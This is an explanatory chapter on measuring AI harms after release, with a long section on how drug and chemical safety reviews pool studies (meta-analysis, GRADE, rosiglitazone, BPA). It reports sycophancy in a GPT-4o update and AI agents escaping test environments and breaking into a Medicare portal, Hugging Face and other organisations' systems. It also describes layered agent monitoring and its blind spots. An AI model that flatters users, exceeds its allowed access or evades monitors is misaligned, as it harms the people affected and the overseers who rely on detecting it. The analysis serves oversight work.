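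One of the trial's senior authors has therefore proposed running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust them. Under this schedule, a model may be in use for months before anyone measures its uplift. That delay may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. It is much harder to defend for an open-weight model such as Beam, because the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

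Even a large trial covers only one kind of threat. The eight-week trial tested whether novices could carry out established laboratory work. It didn't test whether AI could help a team of experts design something new, which would be harder to study because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial that recruits only novices leaves out some of the people AI could help most.

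## What observation of models in use adds

A trial includes only the people researchers recruit, doing tasks the researchers set. After release, observers can study how people actually use a model, so they don't have to assume that test prompts resemble real ones. But their data are less complete than a tester's, which include the number of trials and the result of each. A developer may know how often people used a model but seldom learns what they did afterwards, and outsiders usually know neither.

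### Who counts, and what they miss

A harm rate is the number of harmful outcomes divided by the number of uses that could have led to one. Sources of evidence about models in use differ in how much information they provide about each number.

| Source | Who counts | Numerator | Denominator | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by developers | The developer | Users, messages or agent runs that its software flags | All users, messages or runs in the period | Harm that the software misses or that happens outside the developer's systems |
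| Incident reports and databases | Victims, journalists, developers, database staff | Events that somebody noticed and reported | Usually none | Events that nobody noticed, linked to a model or made public |
| Studies of users | Researchers | Participants with a given outcome | All participants | Rare or slow harms, and people who don't take part |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI now monitors its own agents. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. If three such layers worked in sequence, and each passed on 90 percent of the real problems it received, only about 73 percent would reach a person. A developer can't monitor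 an open-weight model this way when it runs on somebody else's computer.

Incident databases depend on what people notice and how the database classifies it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps one. An AI system classified its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), which draws on a press article. The system found no sign of actual harm, so it labelled the event a "hazard", which could lead to harm, rather than an "incident". A count of incidents alone would omit this event, even though its title reports security breaches.

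People may also know about an event and not report it. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked a German wiki, but only after Reuters first reported the attack. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Studies of users have a known number of participants, so they can estimate how common an outcome is, and with random assignment they can also show whether the model caused it. But they are too small to detect rare problems reliably. If 0.07 percent of users have some serious problem in a given week, a one-week study of 1,000 users has about a 50 percent chance of including none of them.

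### Reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators have long relied on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect that a medicine has caused a reaction. From these reports alone, a regulator can't tell how many reactions went unreported or how many people took the drug without trouble. Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of liver damage. If one case in ten is reported and a million people took the drug, there were 300 cases, or 3 per 10,000 people. But if one case in 100 is reported and only 100,000 people took it, the same 30 reports imply 3,000 cases, or 300 per 10,000 people, a rate 100 times as high.

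The reports are still useful for finding signals of possible harm. If liver damage makes up 6 percent of the reports about one drug and 1 percent of those about all other drugs, regulators have a reason to investigate. The ratio of 6 isn't a risk ratio, and news coverage can raise it by prompting people to report. To get a rate, researchers have to use medical records or run a study.

Researchers could use the same method to compare AI models if they had enough reports in consistent categories. That will be difficult while the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour, a gap OpenAI admitted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they often keep records of what their models did. After one report, they can search those records for similar events that nobody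 noticed at the time.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a model update. The results of its automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more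 concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive.

The good results included no evidence of sycophancy because none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

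A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test. Adding more users would have made the estimate more precise, but the test would still have measured the wrong thing, which was whether users were pleased. The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI conceding that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

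The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised to block releases because of testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. This seems right for a case like this one, though it is easier to see in hindsight. If testers find most new models slightly off, their unease is weak evidence that anything is wrong. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

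The problem became clear within about three days of the update's release. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours. Observation worked quickly because the change affected many conversations, was visible to users, and had begun on a known date. But OpenAI detected only the behaviour and not its consequences, and its account includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice during those days.

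### Rare signs among 800 million users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
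| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The conversions are correct, but adding them up to 2.96 million people would count some users more than once, because some show more than one sign. The total lies between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all. The figures also can't give a total for the year. The number of people who showed signs of psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week.

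Chance adds little uncertainty with numbers this large. Even a sample of one million users would put the 0.07 percent figure between about 0.065 and 0.075 percent. The main uncertainty is in the classification. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

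To see how much this matters, let f be the share of users that a system flags, r its recall (the share of real cases it catches) and u the share of unaffected users it flags by mistake. If the true share is p, then f = rp + u(1 − p), so p = (f − u)/(r − u). OpenAI published neither r nor u, and it didn't specify whether its estimates already allow for such errors. If 0.07 percent is simply the share of users that the system flagged, the true number could be any of these:

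| Share of real cases caught | Unaffected users flagged by mistake | True number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 622,000 |
| 50% | None | 1.12 million |
| 90% | 35 in 100,000 | 311,000 |
| 50% | 35 in 100,000 | 560,000 |

Even a system that wrongly flags only 35 unaffected people in 100,000 would make half of all the flags here false. At 70 in 100,000, there might be no real cases at all. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also reports that clinicians rating the model's responses agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, but this agreement rate doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI detects users in distress.

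The estimates count people who show signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Attributing any of the distress to ChatGPT would require comparing these users with similar people who don't use it.

Readers also can't work out how many of these people got a bad answer. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated grader found that the new GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. The remaining 8 percent can't be applied to the 560,000 people, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For real conversations, it gives only a relative improvement, an estimated 65 percent fall in unsatisfactory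 responses. That is well below the 89 percent fall on the test, where the rate went from 73 to 8 percent.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on documents the government released to parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

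The agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Monitoring public ChatGPT conversations would therefore have missed it. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 11 August, during a review of past runs. OpenAI had started the review because its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later.

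| Period in 2026, Australian time | OpenAI | Services Australia | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to about 12 August (54 days) | Did not know | Did not know | Did not know |
| About 12 August to 11 September (30 days) | Knew | Did not know | Did not know |
| 11 to 24 September (13 days) | Knew | Had the report and was checking it | Did not know |

In July, OpenAI and the Australian government could both have said truthfully that they knew of no such incident. This would have been almost no evidence that none had occurred, because an intrusion could easily go unnoticed, as this one had. The government's own systems had missed it too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. From mid-August, OpenAI could no longer have made the statement truthfully, though the government could still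 have made it sincerely.

The number of known incidents then rose as OpenAI kept searching. In September it disclosed six more cases of unintended behaviour, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Mint, *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*), and still had months of work left on about 50 petabytes of data. This increase can't show whether the agents were behaving worse, because OpenAI was also searching much harder.

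Anthropic had a similar delay. At the end of July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. CTech dates the earliest of these incidents to April. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and its head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary hearing that it found no similar cases on Australian sites. Because Anthropic searched for cases, this result is much stronger evidence than "no known incidents". How much stronger depends on what share of real cases the search would catch, which Anthropic could measure by hiding known cases among the transcripts.

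OpenAI has tried something like this with its new monitoring system. It replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September the system also caught a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Both detection times are large improvements on 54 days. But the replay is a single positive control, and OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like. Detection times also cover only the incidents that a system detects, so they can be short even if it misses many others.

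Australia's government has accepted the recommendations of a rapid review of the breaches. The 18 recommendations include mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A time limit that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

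### What months without reported harm can show

The rule of three can be adapted to a lack of harm reports after a model's release. Suppose people use the model N times and each harm has a chance d of being reported. With no reports, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/(Nd), assuming harms occur and are reported independently. Multiplying by N gives the number of harms that could have happened without any being reported, about 3/d, which does not depend on how often the model is used.

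A harm is reported only if someone notices it, connects it to the model and passes the information on. If the chances of these steps are 50, 20 and 10 percent, the chance of a report, d, is 1 percent, and up to about 300 harms could have happened without a single report. If d is one in 10,000, up to about 30,000 could have. In the first weeks after the Medicare intrusion, d was close to zero for that kind of event, so the absence of reports put practically no upper limit on how many had happened.

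| Harm | How frequent | How visible | How attributable | What months of silence show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery after an update | Affects many conversations | Users can see it | Starts on a known date | A lot |
| A mental-health crisis | Rare per user, but many people in total | Partly, in conversations | Hard to separate from other causes | Little about the model's part in it |
| An agent breaking into a computer system | Unknown | Often only in records that somebody has to search | Easy once someone finds the records | Little until somebody searches |
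| Help with a biological weapon | Very rare | Perhaps not until an attack | Hard, because an attacker may use many sources | Almost nothing |

Observation can easily be better evidence of frequent, visible and attributable harms than testing before release, because it covers a huge number of real users. It is much weaker evidence of the dangers that worry developers most, and it can find them only after some harm has begun. A developer that makes monitoring a condition of release still has to monitor for the right thing. For example, anyone who checked only the scores from AISI's 122 hacking runs would have missed the agents' harmful actions.

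The age of a clean record matters as well. Harms take time to come to light, so the latest months nearly always look cleaner than they were. On 31 July 2026, six weeks after the agent read the Medicare files, the public record for June still didn't include the intrusion into an Australian government website. Updates to a model also matter, because observations from before an update are weaker evidence about the current version.

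## How reviews of drugs and chemicals combine mixed results

Researchers who assess medicines and chemicals have long had to draw one conclusion from studies that disagree. Their standard method is the systematic review, in which a team decides in advance how to find, judge and combine the studies, and then reports each step so that other people can check it. Cochrane's *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022) divides the work into ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. (Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews in medicine.)

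Meta-analysis, the calculation of a combined result, is part of the eighth step. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that the result can be very misleading if reviewers have neglected the earlier steps.

### From a question to a set of studies

Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, reviewed trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that may cause heart problems. They compared adults who took the drug for at least 24 weeks with adults in the same trials who didn't, looking at heart attacks, heart failure and deaths. They also posted a protocol, a plan of their methods, which serves the same purpose as registering a trial's main outcome in advance. They later added four subgroup comparisons and labelled them as unplanned.

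The reviewers searched medical databases, trial registries and the manufacturer's own records, because journals alone are incomplete. After removing duplicates, they had 4,604 records from the databases. They read 273 in full, kept 80, and obtained usable data from 75. Trials from registries, earlier reviews and the manufacturer brought the total to 136. They selected trials by their design, such as the minimum of 24 weeks, not by their results.

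Reviewers next judge each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or reporting could have pushed the result away from the truth. Cochrane distinguishes bias from imprecision, which comes from random error. Averaging many repeats of the same study would cancel out the random errors but not the bias. Meta-analysis therefore reduces imprecision but doesn't remove bias, and combining ten studies with the same flaw can produce a very precise wrong answer. In the rosiglitazone review, 33 of the 34 trials with data on individual patients had a low risk of bias from how they randomised people, but 30 had a high or unclear risk from missing outcome data.

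The team then decides whether to pool the results at all. Deeks and colleagues say the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes should be similar enough for the average to be meaningful. They accept combining different kinds of studies if the question is broad enough to cover them all. This is their reply to the common complaint that reviewers mix studies that are too dissimilar.

### Why counting significant studies fails

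If three of ten studies find a statistically significant harm, counting each study as one vote gives a result of seven to three in favour of safety. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this kind of vote counting unacceptable because it counts a study that was too small to detect a harm as evidence against the harm. Two studies can find exactly the same effect and still be counted on opposite sides if only one was large enough to reach significance.

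Adding studies can make vote counting less accurate. If the harm is real and each study has 30 percent power to detect it, the chance that a majority will be significant is about 5 percent with ten studies and about 0.1 percent with fifty. Pooling the results would instead give a more precise estimate with each added study. Vote counting would have rejected the clot-dissolving drugs by 19 studies to 5, although they saved lives.

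Reviewers can count votes more safely by using the direction of each result and ignoring its statistical significance. If a drug has no effect, about half of the estimates should point towards harm. With ten studies, a split of nine to one or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. But this count doesn't measure the size of the harm, and it gives a study of 20 people the same vote as a study of 20,000. McKenzie and Brennan suggest using it when the studies report little more than a direction. They also point out that writers who use phrases like "most studies found" are often counting votes without noticing.

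### Averaging four studies

Reviewers shouldn't simply add up all the patients either. Wallach and colleagues had data on individual patients for 33 trials that met all their criteria. When they compared people within each trial and then combined the comparisons, the odds of having a heart attack, having heart failure or dying were 33 percent higher with rosiglitazone than in the control groups. Adding up the patients across trials makes the drug look harmless, because 2.3 percent of people on rosiglitazone had one of these outcomes, compared with 2.4 percent of people in the control groups.

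Adding together the counts from several trials can reverse their result if the trials with low-risk patients put a larger share of them on the drug. Suppose one trial has 100 adverse events among 1,000 people on a drug and 80 among 1,000 controls, and another has 12 among 2,000 people on the drug and 5 among 1,000 controls. The drug group has the higher rate in both trials, but in the combined counts its rate is 3.7 percent and the controls' rate is 4.3 percent.

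A meta-analysis avoids this by calculating a weighted average of one estimate from each study. For ratios, reviewers use logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving of risk are equally far from no effect. In this invented example, four studies of a possible harm each have a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.2 on the log scale.

| Study | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
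|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.55 to 1.21 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.91 to 2.00 |
| D | 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.66 to 3.64 |

The simplest method, a fixed-effect analysis, usually assumes that all the studies measure the same true effect. It weights each study by w = 1/SE², where SE is the study's standard error, so more precise studies count for more. Here every weight is 25 and the average is 0.25, a risk ratio of 1.28. The standard error of the average is 1/√100, or 0.1, which gives an interval for the risk ratio from 1.06 to 1.56 and, taken at face value, significant evidence of harm.

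The assumption looks wrong, however, because the studies differ too much. To check, reviewers calculate Q, which is the sum of w(y − M)² over the studies, where y is each study's log risk ratio and M is the weighted average:

Q = 25 × (0.45² + 0.25² + 0.05² + 0.65²) = 17.25

If the results of the k studies differed only by chance, Q would average about k − 1, or 3 here, and would be 17.25 or more less than once in 1,000 times. With few or small studies, Q often fails to detect real differences, so a non-significant Q is not evidence that the studies agree. Altman and Bland warned against the same mistake in interpreting single studies.

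I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. It equals (Q − (k − 1))/Q, which here is 14.25/17.25, or 83 percent. Because I² is a proportion, it doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. With the same spread of true effects but studies four times as large, I² would be about 95 percent.

Tau² does measure the spread of the true effects. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide Q − (k − 1) by Σw − Σw²/Σw, where Σ means "the sum of". This gives 14.25/75, or 0.19. Its square root, tau, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects on the log scale, about 0.44.

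A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects differ and usually that they follow a normal distribution. It adds tau² to each study's squared standard error, so each weight becomes 1/(SE² + tau²), or 1/0.23. The average is still 1.28 because the four weights are equal, but its standard error rises to √(0.23/4), about 0.24. The 95 percent interval is now 0.80 to 2.05, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

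A random-effects analysis also weights large and small studies more evenly than a fixed-effect analysis does. In a Cochrane example on inpatient rehabilitation, the most precise of five trials gets 39 percent of the weight in a fixed-effect analysis and 34 percent in a random-effects one. The more even weighting is a drawback if small studies exaggerate the effect, because it gives them more influence on the average.

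### What the average leaves out

The pooled result for the four studies is not significant, although study D found clear harm. Both statements are correct because the random-effects interval describes uncertainty about the average of all the true effects, and that average can be close to no effect even when some individual effects are large. A reviewer who reports only "1.28, not significant" leaves out the harm in study D, which is the most important result in the table.

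A prediction interval gives a better idea of what might happen somewhere new. It combines the spread of the true effects with the uncertainty about their average:

M ± t × √(tau² + SE(M)²)

SE(M) is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer studies. With k − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2 for these four studies, t is 4.30, and the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.15 to 10.9. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1 degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to 0.26 to 6.25. Either way, the effect in a new, similar setting could be strongly protective or very harmful. The difference between the two intervals is a sign that four studies can't measure heterogeneity well. Deeks and colleagues encourage reviewers to give prediction intervals only when they have a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more.

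Without study D, the other three give an average of 1.03, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.37, and most of the heterogeneity disappears. But removing a study because of its result can easily introduce bias, since reviewers can nearly always find some feature that makes an unwelcome study unusual. It is fairer to report the analysis with and without D and look for a reason for the difference, such as a higher dose or longer follow-up in D. A difference between high and low doses would deserve some confidence if reviewers had planned that comparison in the protocol, but it is only a hypothesis for the next study if they thought of it after seeing the results. Anyone about to use the high dose should still pay more attention to D than to the average.

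Reviewers have not always taken heterogeneity this seriously. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model. It found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of them, and none of those 26 explained why they had not used the model.

### When reviewers don't pool

Sometimes reviewers can't calculate an average because studies report no standard errors or measure the outcome in ways that can't be converted to a common scale. McKenzie and Brennan recommend putting the results in a table, grouped by the feature that matters most for interpreting them, and stating which method of synthesis the reviewers used. A review that only describes its studies one by one leaves readers to combine them, and many will just count the studies on each side. If the studies are badly biased, a well-organised table may be the most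 that reviewers can responsibly offer.

Reviewers can also report the median and range of the estimates. For the four studies, the median risk ratio is 1.16 and the range is 0.82 to 2.46. Another option is Fisher's method, which combines the P values from each study's one-sided test for harm by calculating −2Σ ln P. In the example this is 32.3, on 8 degrees of freedom, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 12,000 times. This is very strong evidence of harm, although the average of the same four studies was not significant.

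Fisher's method tests whether the harm exists in at least one study, which may be what a safety reviewer wants to know. It doesn't measure how large the harm is or how many settings it occurs in, and a single biased study can produce the whole result.

Many reviewers also analyse randomised trials separately from observational studies, in which people choose their own treatment or exposure, because the two designs have different sources of bias. If both groups of studies point the same way, they support a stronger conclusion than either would alone. If they disagree, reviewers can check whether those biases explain why. McKenzie and Brennan caution that none of these methods removes the differences between studies. If the studies are too different for an average to make sense, a count of their directions will be hard to interpret too.

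### Rating the certainty of the evidence

After the synthesis, reviewers rate how confident they are that the combined estimate is close to the truth. The most common system is GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials traditionally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating. The table shows how these reasons apply to the evidence on heart attacks that Wallach and colleagues collected.

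| GRADE domain | Reason to lower the rating | Rosiglitazone and heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran or reported the studies | Many trials had missing outcome data |
| Inconsistency | Results differ more than chance would explain | No sign of this, since I² was 0 |
| Indirectness | The people, treatment or outcome don't match the question | Half of the patient-level trials lasted 24 weeks or less, but people take the drug for years |
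| Imprecision | The interval includes importantly different effects | The odds ratio from patient-level data was 1.17, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Publication bias | Studies or results are probably missing | A statistical check found a warning sign in the patient-level trials, but not in the full set |

A team could reasonably choose moderate or low certainty here. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, grows with the dose, or was probably underestimated because of the likely biases.

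Low certainty doesn't mean the effect is small or absent. In the four-study example, reviewers would probably lower the rating for both inconsistency and imprecision, even though one study found that the risk more than doubled. GRADE leaves a lot to judgement, and two careful teams can reach different ratings. But each team has to give its reason under each heading, so readers can see where the teams disagree.

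### Joining human, animal and laboratory evidence

Toxicologists can rarely run randomised trials, because it would be unethical to give people a chemical to find out whether it harms them. They rely instead on observational studies of people, experiments on animals, and laboratory work on cells and molecules. Averaging the results of a rat study and a survey of factory workers would be meaningless, so toxicologists combine the conclusions drawn from each kind of evidence.

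The US National Toxicology Program's Office of Health Assessment and Translation, or OHAT, developed a widely used method for this by adapting GRADE. Reviewers rate the human and animal studies separately. The starting level depends on four features of the design:

- whether the researchers controlled the exposure
- whether the exposure came before the outcome
- whether they had outcome data on individuals
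- whether they used a comparison group

An animal experiment usually has all four features and starts at high confidence. A study that follows people over time normally lacks only controlled exposure and starts at moderate confidence. A survey that measures exposure and illness at the same time starts at low confidence. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistency, or raise it for reasons such as a clear relationship between dose and effect.

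Next, reviewers convert their confidence in the studies into a level of evidence about the hazard. Under OHAT's method, high, moderate or low confidence that a chemical causes an effect becomes high, moderate or low evidence of that effect. But reviewers can conclude that there is "evidence of no health effect" only if they have high confidence in the studies. With anything less, null findings count as inadequate evidence. This keeps reviewers from claiming a chemical is safe because a few weak studies found nothing.

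In the last step, reviewers combine the levels of evidence from human and animal studies to classify the chemical as a known, presumed or suspected hazard to people, or as not classifiable. Laboratory evidence can raise this classification, or lower it if, for example, the mechanism behind an effect in rats doesn't exist in humans. In 2016, the National Toxicology Program used the method on PFOA, an industrial chemical that persists in the body. It found a high level of evidence from animals and a moderate level from people that PFOA weakens the antibody response, and concluded that PFOA was a presumed hazard to the human immune system.

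### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

American regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999, and annual sales reached about $3.3 billion by 2006. In May 2007, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski) combined 42 trials. The trials had randomly assigned 15,560 patients to rosiglitazone and 12,283 to other treatments, according to *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death* (Tanne). The odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of dying from heart or circulatory disease were 64 percent higher, but the confidence interval, 0.98 to 2.74, just included 1, which would mean no effect.

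Most of these trials were short and were not designed to study heart attacks, so they recorded very few. Many recorded none, and critics objected that Nissen and Wolski's method left those trials out. They used Peto's method, which compares the number of events in the drug group with the number expected if the drug had no effect. In a trial without events, both numbers are zero, so the trial adds nothing to the estimate.

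Deeks and colleagues defend excluding trials with no events in either group from an analysis of ratios, because these trials don't indicate which group has the higher risk. The argument for including them is that thousands of patients without a heart attack put an upper limit on the absolute risk. Reviewers can include them by calculating a risk difference, which is zero for these trials.

Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, tested how much this choice matters. They found 54 eligible trials on the manufacturer's website, of which 16 had no heart attacks and 31 had no deaths from heart or circulatory disease. In a risk-difference analysis of all 54, neither harm was significant (P = 0.06 for heart attacks and 0.16 for deaths). They also ran a version of the original ratio analysis that kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups,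 and there both harms were significant (P = 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for deaths). Both approaches are reasonable, and a company or a critic could have picked either.

The loss of significance in the risk-difference analysis is weak evidence of safety because, as Deeks and colleagues warn, this kind of analysis has low power when events are rare. Many programs also tend to pull the estimate towards no difference when a trial has events in only one group, because they add half an event to each cell of its table to avoid dividing by zero. NEJM Clinician reported a re-analysis in which the estimated increase in deaths fell from 64 percent to between 17 and 51 percent, depending on the method. Friedrich and colleagues think that bias towards no effect strongly influenced the re-analysis that used these methods.

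Later reviews had more trials. The table gives their results for heart attacks.

| Analysis | Trials in the calculation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 42 trials reviewed | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Nissen and Wolski's update, 2010 | 56 trials reviewed | About 1.28 to 1.39, depending on the analysis |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient-level data | 30 | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
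| Wallach and colleagues, all data, without trials that had no heart attacks | 60 | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |
| Wallach and colleagues, all data, with those trials | 136 | 1.08 (0.89 to 1.31) |

By these figures, the dispute over trials with no events mattered less than it seemed. When Wallach and colleagues added 76 such trials, the odds ratio moved from 1.09 to 1.08. The 2010 update also found a similar hazard when it included them, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Including them made more difference for deaths, where Wallach and colleagues' estimate fell from 1.12 to 1.00.

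Most of the disagreement about heart attacks arises because the trials recorded so few of them. Nearly all the estimates lie between 1.1 and 1.4, but small decisions about which trials to include change whether the interval includes 1, meaning no effect. Sorting the analyses into "significant" and "not significant" therefore makes them appear to conflict sharply, even though their intervals overlap heavily. Singh and Loke, who had published their own meta-analysis, made much the same point in a reply to Friedrich and colleagues, saying that the consistency of the results mattered more than the exact P values.

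The quality of the data was a separate problem, which no choice of formula could fix. Wallach and colleagues obtained records of individual patients for 29 trials, and in 26 of them found more heart attacks than the company's summaries had listed. In 66 percent of a set of 54 trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2010, a larger share of the control group than of the rosiglitazone group also dropped out, according to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*. If researchers stopped recording heart attacks among people who had left, this would make rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

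RECORD, a large trial that might have settled the matter, randomly assigned 4,447 patients and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio, a comparison of event rates over time, of 0.99 for hospitalization or death from heart or circulatory disease (interval 0.85 to 1.16). That was reassuring about the drug, but for heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63). This null result does not contradict the 2007 estimate of 1.43, which is well inside the interval. Critics also attacked the trial's design and conduct. How much to trust RECORD matters because it had 649 of the events in Wallach and colleagues' combined outcome, more than the 493 in the other 33 trials together. Including it lowers the odds ratio for that outcome from 1.33 to 1.17.

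Regulators' decisions followed the evidence only loosely. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart problems. The FDA then added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. In 2010, European regulators suspended the drug, while the FDA kept it available under tight restrictions. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the RECORD trial at the FDA's request and, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, confirmed its original findings. The FDA withdrew the restrictions in 2013.

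Both regulators had much the same trials in 2010, so the statistics alone can't explain their different decisions. They also had to decide how much uncertainty to accept about a drug that patients could replace with others. Friedrich and colleagues thought doctors could reasonably stop prescribing it without waiting for a definitive answer. The evidence on heart failure was clearer all along. Wallach and colleagues found 54 percent higher odds of heart failure, with an interval from 14 to 109 percent.

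### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in some plastics and in the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. Regulators have studied it for decades and reached different conclusions. In 2014, after a four-year review of more than 300 studies, the FDA concluded that BPA was safe at the levels then found in food. In April 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was a health concern for people with average as well as high exposure. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disagreed the same month and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's.

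These limits are tolerable daily intakes, the amounts a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Toxicologists usually start from a dose that has little or no effect in animals, convert it to an equivalent dose for humans, and divide by a safety factor to allow for differences between species and between people.

| Body and year | Tolerable daily intake per kilogram of body weight |
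|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | 50,000 nanograms |
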